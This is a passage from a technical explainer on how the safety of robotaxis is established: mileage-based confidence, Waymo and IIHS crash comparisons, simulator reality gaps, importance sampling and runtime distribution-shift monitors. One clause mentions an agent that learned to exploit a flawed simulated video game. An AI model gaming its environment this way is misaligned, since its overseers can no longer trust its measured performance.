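| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further clean miles needed there |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

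A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles, which would take a fleet of Waymo's size about five weeks at its early 2026 pace. A doubt of 20% would take most of a year, during which the software would probably change again. It would also require more than the 69 million miles needed in the first city, because the assessor began with a strong belief about the first city but believes only that the second is probably no worse.

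The 99% has to come from knowledge of how the two cities differ. In the construction-zone example, somebody who knew roadworks were ten times as common in the second city would be certain it was worse. Somebody who hadn't looked might still enter 99%, because the formula doesn't test whether the figure is justified.

Poor records can also undermine the method. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by stopping a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log records only the total number of failures, the assessor doesn't know how many allowed a dangerous manoeuvre. The paper proves that apparently cautious ways of filling in this missing detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The detail is hard to recover later, because if the car brakes and nothing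 happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking.

### Robotaxi crash rates

Waymo publishes the most data of any robotaxi company. Its figures through June 2026 compare its cars with human drivers on surface streets in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
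| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The top row comes from only three Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Chance alone can't plausibly explain that gap. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if there have been no deaths.

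The human benchmark needs adjusting because robotaxis do not drive where the average person drives. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and eight downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3.2. A robotaxi that does 70% of its driving downtown and has four crashes per million miles has a crash rate 25% higher than that average. But human drivers with the same mix of streets would average 6.2, so the robotaxi's rate is about 35% lower than theirs.

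Waymo makes this correction by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo does not correct for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. The benchmark is therefore too low, and unfair to Waymo, if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, and too high if they do a smaller share.

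The benchmark for injuries of any severity is also adjusted for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate, and underreporting may vary between cities.

### Independent comparisons and disputes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

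IIHS's researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, and they kept 22% of the 736 they considered from all companies. Relying on these judgements makes the result less certain than its sample size suggests. But Waymo had 64 driverless crashes that counted, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate, so a few wrong judgements could not reverse the finding.

The results vary widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but for injury crashes, a different outcome.

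The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes Henry Liu as saying he had not seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis" of automated-vehicle safety. IIHS's study comes close to providing one, although it relies on mileage that Waymo chose to disclose. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS notes that no national rule requires companies to publish this data.

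Empty cars complicate the comparison because they contain nobody to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of crashes involving several companies' driverless cars caused an injury, against 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. They probably explain much less of the gap in crash rates, because Waymo's airbag figures show the same 82% reduction as its injury figures, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

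Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. The difference could mean that the cars are very good at not hitting things, or partly that they brake in ways that surprise the driver behind. Jang found no sign of such braking in how the cars were moving at impact. Still, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%, and these make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes.

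Other disputes are about which human drivers to use as the benchmark. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and it improves as cars do. Kalra and Paddock point out that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. However, comparing Waymo only with drivers of newer cars changes the result less than one might expect. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

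A group called Impact NYC claims that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this is wrong. Professional drivers are a fair benchmark for a taxi service, but Waymo's published mileage includes none in New York, so the comparison sets Waymo's crash rate in other cities against the rate for New York drivers. Crash rates can differ greatly between cities. In Waymo's data, the human rate of serious crashes is 2.6 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles.

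Deaths remain the largest gap in the evidence. Koopman told The New Republic that nobody has enough data yet to know anything about fatalities, and that Waymo will need about a billion miles. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that total in about four more years. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo describes its cars as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". Its data support that claim for serious injuries, but the factor is 5.6 for injuries of any severity and unknown for deaths.

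### A serious defect inside a good average

A car with a low average crash rate can still be very dangerous in a rare condition. Suppose a new defect causes one injury crash per 1,000 miles in a condition that accounts for one in every 10,000 miles driven. The defect would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles to the overall rate. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, which is still 80% below the human benchmark. Within that condition, though, the car would be more than 250 times as dangerous as an average human driver.

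The people at risk may also differ from those who benefit. If the condition is roadworks, most passengers and other drivers are safer than before, but road workers are in much more danger. An average over all miles counts every injury equally but can't show that a small group suffers most of the new ones.

Some defects don't appear in crash statistics. Northeastern University's *How safe are self-driving cars really?* (2025) reports that experts consider automated vehicles a net good. It was published in the same month as Waymo's school-bus recall, but the recall is compatible with the experts' view because Waymo knew of no collisions from that defect. Waymo's published comparison also omits the closed-lane incidents because it excludes freeways.

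Operators can find such defects by recording failures separately for each condition and by counting near misses and traffic violations as well as crashes. But a separate claim about each condition requires enough injury-free miles in that condition. To show with 95% confidence that a robotaxi's injury rate in construction zones is no higher than the benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, an operator would need about 800,000 injury-free miles in construction zones. If construction zones make up one mile in 10,000, the fleet would have to drive eight billion miles, unless the operator seeks out construction zones or simulates them.

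## When can a simulator stand in for the real environment?

Developers use simulators to test a car in rare conditions often and safely. A simulator can start every run at the first cone of a construction zone, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails. Engineers can also move one cone and rerun the scene to see whether the result changes.

A simulator is itself a model of the environment, and the differences between simulated and real runs, which researchers call the reality gap, can mislead testers in two ways. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real road hides real failures. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls this false confidence. A simulator that is harder to drive in produces false alarms, which are failures that would never happen on a real road. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence is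 more serious because it can put a dangerous car on the road.

### Writing scenarios as programs

"A pedestrian hesitates while crossing" describes a scenario in words, but a simulator needs numbers. Testers therefore write a logical scenario, which gives a range for each quantity, and draw concrete scenarios from it by choosing a value within each range. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) traces these levels of description to PEGASUS, a German project on testing automated cars.

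Scenic, a programming language from Berkeley, adds probabilities to the ranges. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes, from which the tester can draw any number of concrete scenes. The standard example is a badly parked car at a random angle to the kerb. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) builds it up line by line. A few more lines make the car pull out as the tested car approaches.

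In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used Scenic to describe a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds and then walks on. The Scenic program samples each value uniformly from its range. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but the distribution isn't meant to describe real pedestrians, so the share of unsafe runs can't be read as a crash rate.

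### Searching for failures

A search for failures works better with a score than with a pass or fail. Fremont and colleagues required the car's centre to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's, and scored each run as the smallest distance minus 2.5. A negative score is a violation, while a small positive score is a near miss, so an optimiser can try similar values next. Random sampling was enough in this case because 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were violations.

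Failures found this way can also show engineers what to fix. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system uses a camera and a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft near the runway's centreline. Seshia and colleagues report that the aircraft strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centreline in 45% of about 4,000 simulations, partly because the network reacted to the plane's own shadow, which changes with the time of day. Retraining the network on simulated images chosen with the same tools cut the figure to 17%. Both percentages come from the simulator, so they don't show how much the network would improve on a real runway.

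Random sampling becomes very slow when failures are rare. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that about 800 million random runs of a simple junction over three weeks produced some 5,000 failures. A commercial driving system is harder to break and much slower to simulate. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested a commercial system for trucks. They had another vehicle cut in and added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random errors.

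They then tried two search methods, with 300 test runs each. In adaptive stress testing, a learning agent chooses the errors and is rewarded more for collisions and for errors that are likely under the assumed noise. This method caused a collision in 94.6% of runs. The other method repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far. It caused nine collisions, in about 3% of runs.

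The 94.6% measures how good the agent is at causing collisions and doesn't estimate how often the truck would crash. The agent also kept finding nearly the same failure. The generative model's nine collisions were more varied and came from errors that were much more likely to occur, which probably makes them more useful to an engineer. By Warner and colleagues' braking criterion, the truck could not have avoided four of them, and the other five were failures of its planner.

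Finding many failures doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of IBM software in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Over 50 years, fixing a hundred such faults would prevent about one failure, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten. To tell these cases apart, testers need to know how likely each failure is in real use.

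### Estimating the probability of failure

Importance sampling lets testers draw dangerous scenarios too often and correct for it afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the assumed probability of scenario $x$ on the road, $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester draws it, and $I(x)$ equal to 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise. After $N$ runs, the estimated probability of failure is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i).$$

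Suppose the car ahead of a robotaxi makes an emergency stop in 0.1% of encounters, and the robotaxi hits it in 2% of those. The probability of a collision per encounter is then 0.00002, or one in 50,000. If emergency stops are as frequent in testing as in real traffic, 10,000 runs would include ten emergency stops and 0.2 collisions on average, so most such tests would record no collisions.

If the tester now makes half of the 10,000 runs emergency stops, about 100 of those 5,000 runs end in a collision, and each collision is weighted by $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The estimate is $100 \times 0.002 / 10{,}000 = 0.00002$, which is correct, with a standard error of about 10%. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) shows that plain sampling needs about $1/(P\varepsilon^2)$ runs for a relative error of $\varepsilon$, which is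 five million here. The improvement in the paper's own experiment was much smaller, because its method had to learn from the runs which conditions were dangerous. On a simulated highway, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

Any error in $p$ carries over to the estimate. If drivers actually make emergency stops in 0.3% of encounters, the true risk is three times as high, but the simulator still produces 100 collisions and the tester reports the same risk. A million runs would reduce the standard error to 1%, but the estimate would still be too low by a factor of three. If the tester took $p$ from the drone recordings in Aachen, where no vehicle ahead braked hard, every emergency stop would have a weight of zero, and the tester would report a risk of zero despite seeing 100 collisions.

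This kind of error is easy to correct once somebody notices it. The 2% collision rate within emergency stops doesn't depend on how often the stops happen, so the tester can multiply it by a better estimate of their frequency without running the simulator again.

A poor choice of $q$ can also mislead. Suppose the robotaxi also collides in one in 10,000 encounters with gentle braking, because of glare. Gentle braking is so common that the total risk is now six times as high. But the tester has only 5,000 such runs and a 61% chance of seeing no collision in them, so the tester will most likely still report a risk of one in 50,000. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) explains that, in theory, $q$ only has to give every possible failure some chance of appearing. In practice, that chance has to be large enough for the failure to appear in the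 number of runs the tester can do.

Warner and colleagues avoid estimating real sensor noise by assuming the largest errors that a specification would allow. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, they set the standard deviation of the position error along the road to two metres. A truck with better sensors should then be safer than the simulated one. This reasoning is reasonable for position errors, but a sensor can also lose a vehicle completely, and position noise doesn't represent that.

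### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont and colleagues tested whether failures found in simulation also happen with a real car. They staged the hesitating pedestrian scenario at GoMentum Station, a test site in California that they had copied in detail in their simulator. They chose seven concrete scenarios and did 23 runs in total with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
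|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 scenarios) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to a failure (3 scenarios) | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe (2 scenarios) | 5 | 0 |

On the track, five of the eight runs of simulated failures (62.5%) were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of the runs of simulated safe cases were safe. The simulator was useful for choosing what to test, since setting up the track took eight people half a day. But 93.3% is weak evidence of safety, because it means that one in 15 runs of the simulated safe cases was unsafe. The sample is also tiny. With only eight runs of simulated failures, the true share that would be unsafe on the track could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nine tenths.

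Individual runs matched less closely than the totals did. In the one surprising run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Some of the difference came from the track equipment, which required staff to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. But even when the researchers reran the simulation with the timings recorded on the track, the simulated paths were about four times as far from the real path as they were from each other.

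Even when a simulation and a track test both find a scenario unsafe, the causes can differ. One scenario that failed in simulation was also unsafe in two track runs. In the first, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and in the second, its planner switched between yielding and going ahead.

### Sensors, physics and people

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) separate some of these causes in a newer experiment, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and compared it with a simulated copy. They tested a neural network that steers directly from camera images and a conventional system that detects obstacles by lidar and then plans a path. They also tested mixed reality, in which the real car drives with its real sensors while a computer inserts virtual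 objects into the sensor data.

| Test | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, difficult track | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, difficult track | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator wrongly predicted failure in the first test and success in the other two. To find the cause of the lidar system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight runs then succeeded in simulation and in reality, so the failures came from perception.

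The simulator's physics was also wrong. Its car's left-turn circle was 45% too tight, while its right-turn circle was much closer to reality, probably because somebody had calibrated it on right turns. This error didn't change the results with true obstacle positions, presumably because the car kept measuring its position and correcting its steering. It could matter more in an emergency stop, when there is little time for corrections. The finding that perception matters most may also not apply to a robotaxi in traffic, since it comes from a model car in a room with a few obstacles.

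Neither experiment tested the behaviour of simulated people. The dummy at GoMentum followed a fixed timetable, as the simulated pedestrian had, so their agreement is no evidence of how a person would react to a car that keeps inching forward. Recorded traffic doesn't react either. If a robotaxi brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the replayed car behind will drive into it, causing a false alarm.

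O'Kelly and colleagues used simulated drivers that react to other cars, trained to imitate people in videos of American highways. They point out that such data can't show how people behave around automated cars. If local drivers have learned to cut in front of robotaxis, the simulated drivers will do so less often than real ones. O'Kelly and colleagues also say that a probability of failure is meaningful only if the distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour can be estimated.

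### Comparing failure rates

A tester who wants a probability from a simulator has to check that its failure rate is close to the real one. Zhao and colleagues split the observed difference into three parts. With $\theta_s$ and $\theta_r$ as the true rates in simulation and on the road, and hats for the measured ones,

$$\hat\theta_s - \hat\theta_r = (\hat\theta_s - \theta_s) + (\theta_s - \theta_r) + (\theta_r - \hat\theta_r).$$

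More simulated runs reduce the first term, and more road data reduces the last. Only a better simulator can reduce the middle term, which is the simulator's bias.

In one illustration, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator, and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9%, which is just enough to meet the 95% requirement. Another 50,000 simulated runs put the near-miss rate at an estimated 2.83%, plus or minus about 0.15 percentage points.

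That margin applies only to the rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a real rate between about 1.8% and 5%, and the 50,000 simulated runs don't narrow that range. The engineers also compared the improved simulator with the same road data that had exposed its faults, so it may have passed partly because they fitted it to those 500 scenarios.

The check does not work for rare failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If the car has no crashes in 500 road scenarios, a simulator in which crashes are impossible will match the data perfectly. For such events, trust in the simulator has to come from other evidence, such as tests of its braking model or its simulated lidar.

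Most research doesn't trace an error through to a test result. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only three report measurements of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. The review calls for paired simulated and real runs, with false confidence and false alarms counted separately. Official guidance is moving in this direction. United Nations guidelines recommend comparing virtual with physical tests and justifying any claim that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also checks virtual results physically, but its procedure permits idealised perception. That looks like a large exception after the model-car experiment, and it means a pass can't show that a car's sensors work.

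### Learned simulators

Engineers build a conventional simulator from equations and hand-made 3D scenes, whereas a learned simulator derives some or all of these from recordings. Some learned simulators rebuild a recorded street so that a virtual camera can move through it. Others generate new video, or predict which parts of the space around a car other objects will occupy. The newest respond to the tested car's actions. Waymo has announced a world model that lets users control the data it generates for several sensors.

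Learned simulators are attractive because they can vary recorded scenes, for example by turning a dry street into a snowy one without anybody modelling snow by hand. They can also narrow the perception gap that misled the tests of the model car. But engineers in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, still report trouble with reflections, materials and objects that change shape. The engineers judge a simulator by its purpose, so one that is good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing a camera.

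Researchers often evaluate generated images by how closely their statistics match those of real images. A better test is whether an object detector makes the same mistakes on both. But neither test shows that objects move correctly. Suppose a lorry ahead of a robotaxi is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road. If the lorry brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 50 metres, and if it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in 40. After one second, its positions in the two cases differ by only half a metre, and every frame of both can look perfect. Yet the ten-metre difference in stopping distance may determine whether the robotaxi hits it. A score that compares single frames can't detect this error because it doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

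Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that realistic images can conceal causal and physical errors. They add that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions for its validity, whereas a learned simulator's validity depends on its data and on how well it generalises. Recordings can confirm such a simulator's predictions only along the path the recording car took, because they don't show what other drivers would have done if the car had swerved.

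If a company trains its simulator and its driving software on the same fleet recordings, both may lack a hazard such as a mattress on the road, and the software can pass every simulated test without encountering one. Optimisation makes the simulator's errors matter more, as it did for the agent that learned to exploit a simulated video game. A search for failures will tend to find situations that the simulator makes too hard, and a driving policy that engineers tune in the simulator will tend to exploit situations that it makes too easy.

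### Error bounds or wider coverage

Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, argues that a model that controls a critical physical system must either predict the result of an action within a certified tolerance or signal that it can't, and that average accuracy is the wrong standard. By this standard, a less accurate model that flags when it is unreliable is better than a more accurate one that fails without warning.

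Ghosh's main example is a model for cooling a data centre. It compressed about a hundred temperature readings into ten or fewer numbers and predicted how they would respond to the cooling settings. Before each prediction it computed a bound on its error, which was a few percent for conditions between those already measured and about ten percent for conditions beyond them. The model also gave a time limit, some tens of seconds ahead, beyond which its predictions should not be trusted. Using the model cut cooling energy by tens of percent in a real facility.

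Ghosh acknowledges the limits of such models. This one worked because the temperatures varied in a few simple patterns, and engineers had to recalibrate the method for each building. Learned models can represent far more complicated behaviour, transfer between sites and predict much further ahead, but they lack a comparable guarantee. Traffic looks like a case for learned models, because physics can bound a lorry's braking distance but not its driver's behaviour, such as whether they will look up from a phone.

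For testing, the choice depends on how the result will be used. A company that is looking for failures should generally prefer coverage, because it can check each failure on a track, as Fremont and colleagues did, and a false alarm wastes only an afternoon. A company that wants to use a million failure-free simulated miles as evidence of safety has no failures to check, so it needs a bound on how much the simulator underestimates the risk of real driving. Nobody has yet produced such a bound for learned traffic simulators.

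## Can a system tell that its assumptions no longer hold?

Road tests and simulations can't cover everything a robotaxi will meet, so the car needs runtime monitors, components that check during operation whether an assumption still holds. A monitor can flag a single unusual input, such as an image of a mattress on the road. It can detect that a whole stream of inputs has changed, perhaps because a camera lens has become scratched. It can also check an explicit assumption, such as "the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s²". A method that does one of these jobs well may not work for the others.

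### Anomaly scores

An anomaly detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more novel inputs but causes more false alarms. One common score is the distance to the nearest training examples. Another is the error a network makes when it reconstructs its input, which will probably be larger for an unfamiliar scene. The NavLab self-driving van used such a network in 1992 as a check on its steering.

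Early attempts to detect unfamiliar inputs performed poorly. Dietterich and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 54 groups of freshwater insects, but real samples from streams also contained leaves, twigs and other species. They tried rejecting images that the classifier labelled with low confidence. The classifier rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects when the threshold was set to make these two error rates equal. In another test, a detector trained on the letters A and B had to reject half of the familiar letters to miss fewer than 5% of the novel ones.

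A better measure of novelty for image classifiers is the largest raw score the network gives to any class, where a low score suggests that the image is novel. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, reports that this method rates a random novel image as more unusual than a random familiar one 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and two distance-based measures did no better than guessing on one set of small photographs.

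Dietterich argues that such networks flag an object because it lacks familiar features, not because it has new ones. If a network was trained without elephants, an elephant gets a low score because its head activates few of the learned features. Its trunk and tusks don't affect the score. A network trained on elephants would therefore still accept an elephant with wings, while a familiar object that is partly hidden may look novel. On a road, a van with a mattress sliding off its roof might pass as an ordinary van, and a pedestrian half hidden behind it might cause a false alarm. Dietterich expects models trained on much broader data to help, because they have features for many more things.

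Newer detectors do better on realistic data, but the results depend heavily on the setting. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows a detector identifying armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats in lidar scans of alleys and rural roads. Two older methods wrongly flagged tree trunks in forests, which would make them nearly useless on a wooded road. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 methods on 14 datasets of tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans. It found that a method chosen because it leads on ordinary photographs is likely to be a poor choice for medical images.

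### False alarms when novelty is rare

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0019,$$

or about 0.2%. In 10,000 inputs there are 500 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 correct ones. At ten inputs a second, the robotaxi would have a false alarm every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. Dietterich's figures of 73% to 91% don't reveal this problem, because they don't depend on how common novel inputs are.

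The car could wait for three alarms in a row. If errors on successive images were independent, it would still catch 86% of novel objects, and 41% of its alarms would be correct. But a tree trunk that looks novel in one image usually looks novel in the next, so waiting helps much less than it would if errors were independent.

### When detection is impossible to learn

A detector has to learn from familiar data alone, since nobody can collect examples of everything still unknown. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when such learning is possible. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error any detector of its type could achieve. It must do so for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

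The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that no algorithm can do this if the pairs include ones that overlap. For example, suppose a plastic bag, which is familiar, and metal debris, which is novel, can produce the same lidar reading. Whether to flag that reading depends on how often each occurs, but the training data contain no debris, so the algorithm can't learn its frequency from them.

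Removing the overlap does not always help. Fang and colleagues prove that for detectors built from standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The set of images a digital camera can produce formally meets this condition, but it is so large that the guarantee is of little use at any realistic sample size. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

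Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They let the amount of data an algorithm needs vary with the distribution. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and novel data does not guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if a gap of known size separates everything novel from everything familiar. Suppose all novel objects differ in width from all familiar ones by more than 30 centimetres. A detector that accepts only objects whose width is within 30 centimetres of a training example's will never accept a novel one, and with enough data it will accept nearly all the familiar ones.

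These theorems show that a detector's guarantee has to rest on an assumption about things nobody has yet observed. Practical detectors may still work, since real data may well have such gaps.

### Changes in a stream of inputs

A change is easier to detect if the monitor can wait for more data. Dietterich describes a standard method that compares the latest $k$ inputs with the $k$ before them. A two-sample test then computes how likely a difference this large would be if both groups came from the same distribution.

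Suppose an anomaly detector flags 5% of a robotaxi's images, and a scratched lens raises this to 10%. A monitor compares the share flagged in the latest group of images with the share in the group just before it. With 100 images in each group, chance alone moves the difference between the shares by three or four percentage points, so the monitor will often miss the change. With 1,000 images in each, chance moves it by only about one point and the rise is clear, but the monitor has to wait for roughly 1,000 new images. If the lens deteriorates slowly, both groups get worse together and the test may never detect it.

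Some changes leave each observation looking normal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated moon lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect, but changes in how the lander responded to its controls were harder, and the detector that found those changes best involved a trade-off with delay.

Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If a monitor runs a daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 days in which nothing changes is over 99%.

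### Betting against the old distribution

Sequential tests can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Conformal test martingales, which date from 2003, do this by simulating a gambler who bets that the distribution has changed. For each new input, the monitor computes the share $p$ of reference inputs that have a lower anomaly score. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, chooses a bet $\eta$ between −1 and 1 before seeing $p$, and then multiplies the wealth by

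$$1 + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

Since $p$ averages one half, this factor averages 1, so no strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

Suppose the gambler always bets $\eta = 1$, and after a change every $p$ is 0.9. Each input then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4, which takes it from 1 to 20 in nine inputs. But before the change, the same bet typically loses about 4% per input. If the change comes after 1,000 inputs, the gambler has almost nothing left and needs about 140 more inputs to reach 20. If it comes after a million, the gambler needs over 130,000 more.

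*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time, who bet nothing until then. In the example, the gambler who starts right after the change has a tiny share of the wealth but has lost none of it. If that gambler makes the right bet at once, the alarm comes after about 42 inputs in the first case and 67 in the second. It comes somewhat later if the gambler must first learn which way to bet.

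In Liu and colleagues' experiments on photographs, corruption began after 8,000 clean images. With 1,000 reference images, their new method detected it after a median of 51 images, against 245 for an earlier martingale. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that no method with a lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid this. Older change detectors avoid it by guaranteeing only a minimum average time until a false alarm, so one will eventually occur. That seems a good trade if an engineer only has to look at some data after an alarm, but a poor one if an alarm grounds a fleet.

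If a monitor keeps adding new inputs to its reference sample, changed inputs soon make later ones look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also addresses this weakness. Liu and colleagues use a fixed sample and charge the gambler a fee on each bet to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 reference inputs and 95% confidence in the sample, the simplest version of this fee hides any change that moves the average $p$ from 0.50 to 0.54, however long it lasts.

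The guarantee also assumes that inputs are independent until the change. Successive images from one car are not independent, since one fog bank can produce a thousand unusual images in a row. An operator could instead use one image per trip across the whole fleet. If 4,000 cars each finish one trip an hour, the fleet collects 51 images in under a minute. This would work for a change that affects every car, such as a faulty software update, but it would be far too slow to protect the first car that drives into a dust storm.

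### Harmless and harmful changes

A monitor that raises an alarm at every change will often do so unnecessarily. For example, a lane-change predictor may still be accurate after a covariate shift, such as heavier traffic from a new housing estate. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that first tries to adapt to changed inputs by reweighting the old examples. It raises an alarm only if the predictor's errors still look abnormal afterwards.

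A second monitor, which checks only the inputs, helps to find the cause of an alarm. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data for reweighting to work. If only the main monitor does, the cause is probably concept shift. In tests on three datasets, the main monitor detected such changes more than three times as fast as a comparable method that tracks errors directly.

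The main monitor needs the correct answers. These are easy to get for lane changes, because the car can check its prediction within two seconds, but much harder to get for a pedestrian the car never detected. Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their theory. Earlier versions omitted an assumption about how new data may depend on the order of past data, and a counterexample with three observations shows that the original theorem was false. They say the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

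### Confidence in named assumptions

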